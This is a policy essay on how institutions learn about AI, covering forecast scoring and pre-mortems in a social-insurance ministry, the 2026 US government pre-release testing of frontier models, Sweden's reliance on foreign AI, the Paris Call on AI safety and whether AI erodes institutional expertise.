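For the pre-mortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, each official imagines that it is 2029 and the appeals system has collapsed, then writes down why. One might write that staff used AI to answer AI-written appeals, and that nobody noticed the appeals and the replies both cited a repealed rule. The ministry can then check the citations in 50 decisions a month. A pre-mortem lets people voice doubts about a plan without seeming disloyal, because everyone has been told to assume that it failed.

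Scenarios test the plan against different futures. Suppose the ministry intends to hire 100 temporary staff if appeals double. That makes sense if most of the new appeals are worthless and just need to be cleared. In another future, most are justified because the agents have found errors that claimants used to miss. The ministry should then correct its original decisions, since extra staff would process the appeals without fixing their cause. Scenarios aren't scored, because they aren't predictions. At the review, the officials ask whether events fell outside all of them.

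Forecast scores can also mislead. An official whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time in the long run still has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right out of ten, so a ministry that ranks its staff on ten questions will partly be ranking luck. A good warning can also look like a mistake if the ministry acts on it. If the ministry reads a forecast that appeals will reach 15,000 and simplifies its benefit rules, appeals may never reach that number. It is better to ask officials what will happen if the rules stay the same, and to record any policy change next to the score. Politics may be harder to deal with, because an opposition party would use a minister's failed predictions against the minister, and officials who expect that will write forecasts too vague to be proved wrong.

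### The turn to national security

The subtitle of Lundblad's *The NatSec Shift* (July 2025), "What is your p(trigger)?", looks like a play on "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. He seems to be asking how likely it is that some event will push AI into the hands of national-security officials. That March, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht had warned against treating the shift as inevitable in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*.

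Within a year the American government had moved a long way in that direction. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that one now exists in practice.

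Lundblad chose a good subject, but his title and subtitle can't be scored as a forecast unless he defines a trigger and sets a date. The June order might count as the trigger or as the result of an earlier one.

As of early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders can see when a model disappears and when it returns, but not what the officials tested, what result would have been bad enough or what changed in those 19 days. Other developers can therefore learn little from the episode about how to make a safer model.

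Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to know how much an approval means, because they can't tell how often the test passes unsafe models. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 90% chance that a new model is safe, and the model then passes the government's test. If the test passes 95% of safe models and only 10% of unsafe ones, the outsider should now be almost 99% confident that the model is safe. If it passes 90% of unsafe ones instead, the outsider should be only about 90.5% confident.

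Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published test could show attackers where to look, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the government could publish how many models it tested, how long the tests took and what kinds of danger it looked for, and let a committee of Congress see the rest. In *Locked Down*, Leicht recommends spreading power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and third parties. Each could then notice mistakes that the others had missed or had an interest in hiding.

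Apollo Research (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, proposes a way to make learning easier even when it happens in secret. A developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that its system does not threaten national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument, including a near miss. As with the ministry's forecasts, the developer would have to say beforehand what it expected.

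### Sweden's dependence and the Paris Call

The withdrawal also matters to countries that rent their AI from American companies. A Swedish agency that had built a service on either model would have needed a substitute for 19 days. In June 2025 Lundblad gave a talk on national sovereignty and AI at Almedalen, Sweden's annual week of political talks. Its title, *Om nationell suveränitet och AI*, shows only the subject. The AI Commission had discussed the same problem the year before. American and Chinese companies own the ten largest AI platforms in the EU. The commission wanted Sweden to build its own capacity in key areas while keeping its access to the latest foreign technology, and it complained that European rules had delayed or prevented the launch of some services. Lundblad was a member of the commission and worked for a company that sold such technology, but the other ten members signed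 the same text.

A country learns different things from having access to AI models than from having the capacity to build them. A hospital that rents a model can learn how its doctors use it, but may not get the records it needs to find out why the model made an error. A contract guaranteeing those records would be much cheaper than building a Swedish model.

None of the titles of Lundblad's essays from May to July 2025 refers to a proposal for an international institution. The commission's proposals mostly concern Sweden's influence in existing bodies. It wanted more Swedes in the European Commission, where they held 2.0% of the posts, compared with the 2.7% that Sweden's population would imply. It also wanted Sweden to submit its views before the European Commission publishes a draft, much as Lundblad had advised companies in his essay on victory. Its other recommendations were a common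 Nordic position in negotiations, closer transatlantic cooperation and technical attachés in important countries.

Working through existing bodies may be realistic. Leicht finds in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that efforts to build institutions before powerful AI arrives have mostly stalled. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) think in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that only a network of many bodies can keep up with the technology, and they advise against consolidating them. A network lets countries try different approaches, which Lundblad favors, but its members can learn from one another only if they record their results in the same way.

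The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, could show whether a loose agreement allows this. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

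The alerts are the most useful part, because a company that hears about another's accident can check its own systems. Leaving out fixed limits also helps, because no one has to renegotiate a treaty when a limit turns out to be wrong. But when a signatory sends no alerts, the others can't tell whether it had no incidents or didn't look for any. There is also no deadline, so a signatory can't be late, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when to be tested.

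Civil aviation has a better arrangement, under which the country investigating a serious accident should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if it can. Investigators follow a common format, and people are more willing to talk to them because they don't assign blame. The signatories in Paris could copy the deadlines and the format without agreeing on any risk limits. That would still leave out most of the leading developers' home governments, and it would do little for victims. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that harm across borders is built into the way companies supply AI, so national liability systems will increasingly fail to compensate people. If the company that sold the café its agent had been abroad with no local assets, the customer could probably have collected only from the café.

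### Whether AI weakens the institutions that have to adapt

All these changes assume that institutions will still be able to learn once they use AI themselves. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey deny this in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They value courts, universities and the press because these institutions can adapt while keeping people's trust, and they argue that AI systems erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people from one another. In the social-insurance ministry, a junior official used to learn the job by writing hundreds of decisions. If she now approves drafts from a model instead, the ministry may have no one in ten years who can see that a draft is wrong, and so may not notice that it has lost this skill.

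The best reply is that this depends on how an institution uses AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Learning as Infrastructure* points out that most bureaucracies were built for stable conditions and need the capacity to learn before they can adapt, so keeping AI out would not be enough to make them good at learning. Lundblad would probably start from Weil's principle that people should arrange thinking to maximise human agency. The ministry could have officials write their own decision before they see the model's, and decide a sample of cases each month without AI. If the unaided decisions got worse from year to year, the ministry would know that it was losing expertise.

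This is slower than approving drafts, so a ministry that bought AI to save money will be tempted to stop doing it. Hartzog and Silbey could fairly say that institutions under pressure rarely choose the slower way. Experienced people also have to judge the monthly sample, so the ministry has to begin while it still employs them.
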